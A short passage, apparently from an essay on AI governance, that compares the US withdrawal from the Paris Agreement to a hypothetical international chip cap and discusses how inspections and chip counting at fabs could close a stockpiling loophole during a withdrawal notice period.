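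The delay before withdrawal kept the United States in the Paris Agreement, but it didn't keep American policy in line with the agreement, because Trump dropped the country's emissions pledge as soon as he announced the exit. A chip cap would have the same weakness if inspectors left when a government gave notice. A departing country could also stockpile uninstalled chips during the notice period and switch them on the day the period ended. The parties could prevent that by counting chips as they leave the fab and keeping inspectors in place until the end of the notice period. The other country would then have most of a year to bargain or prepare before it faced a rival with more chips.
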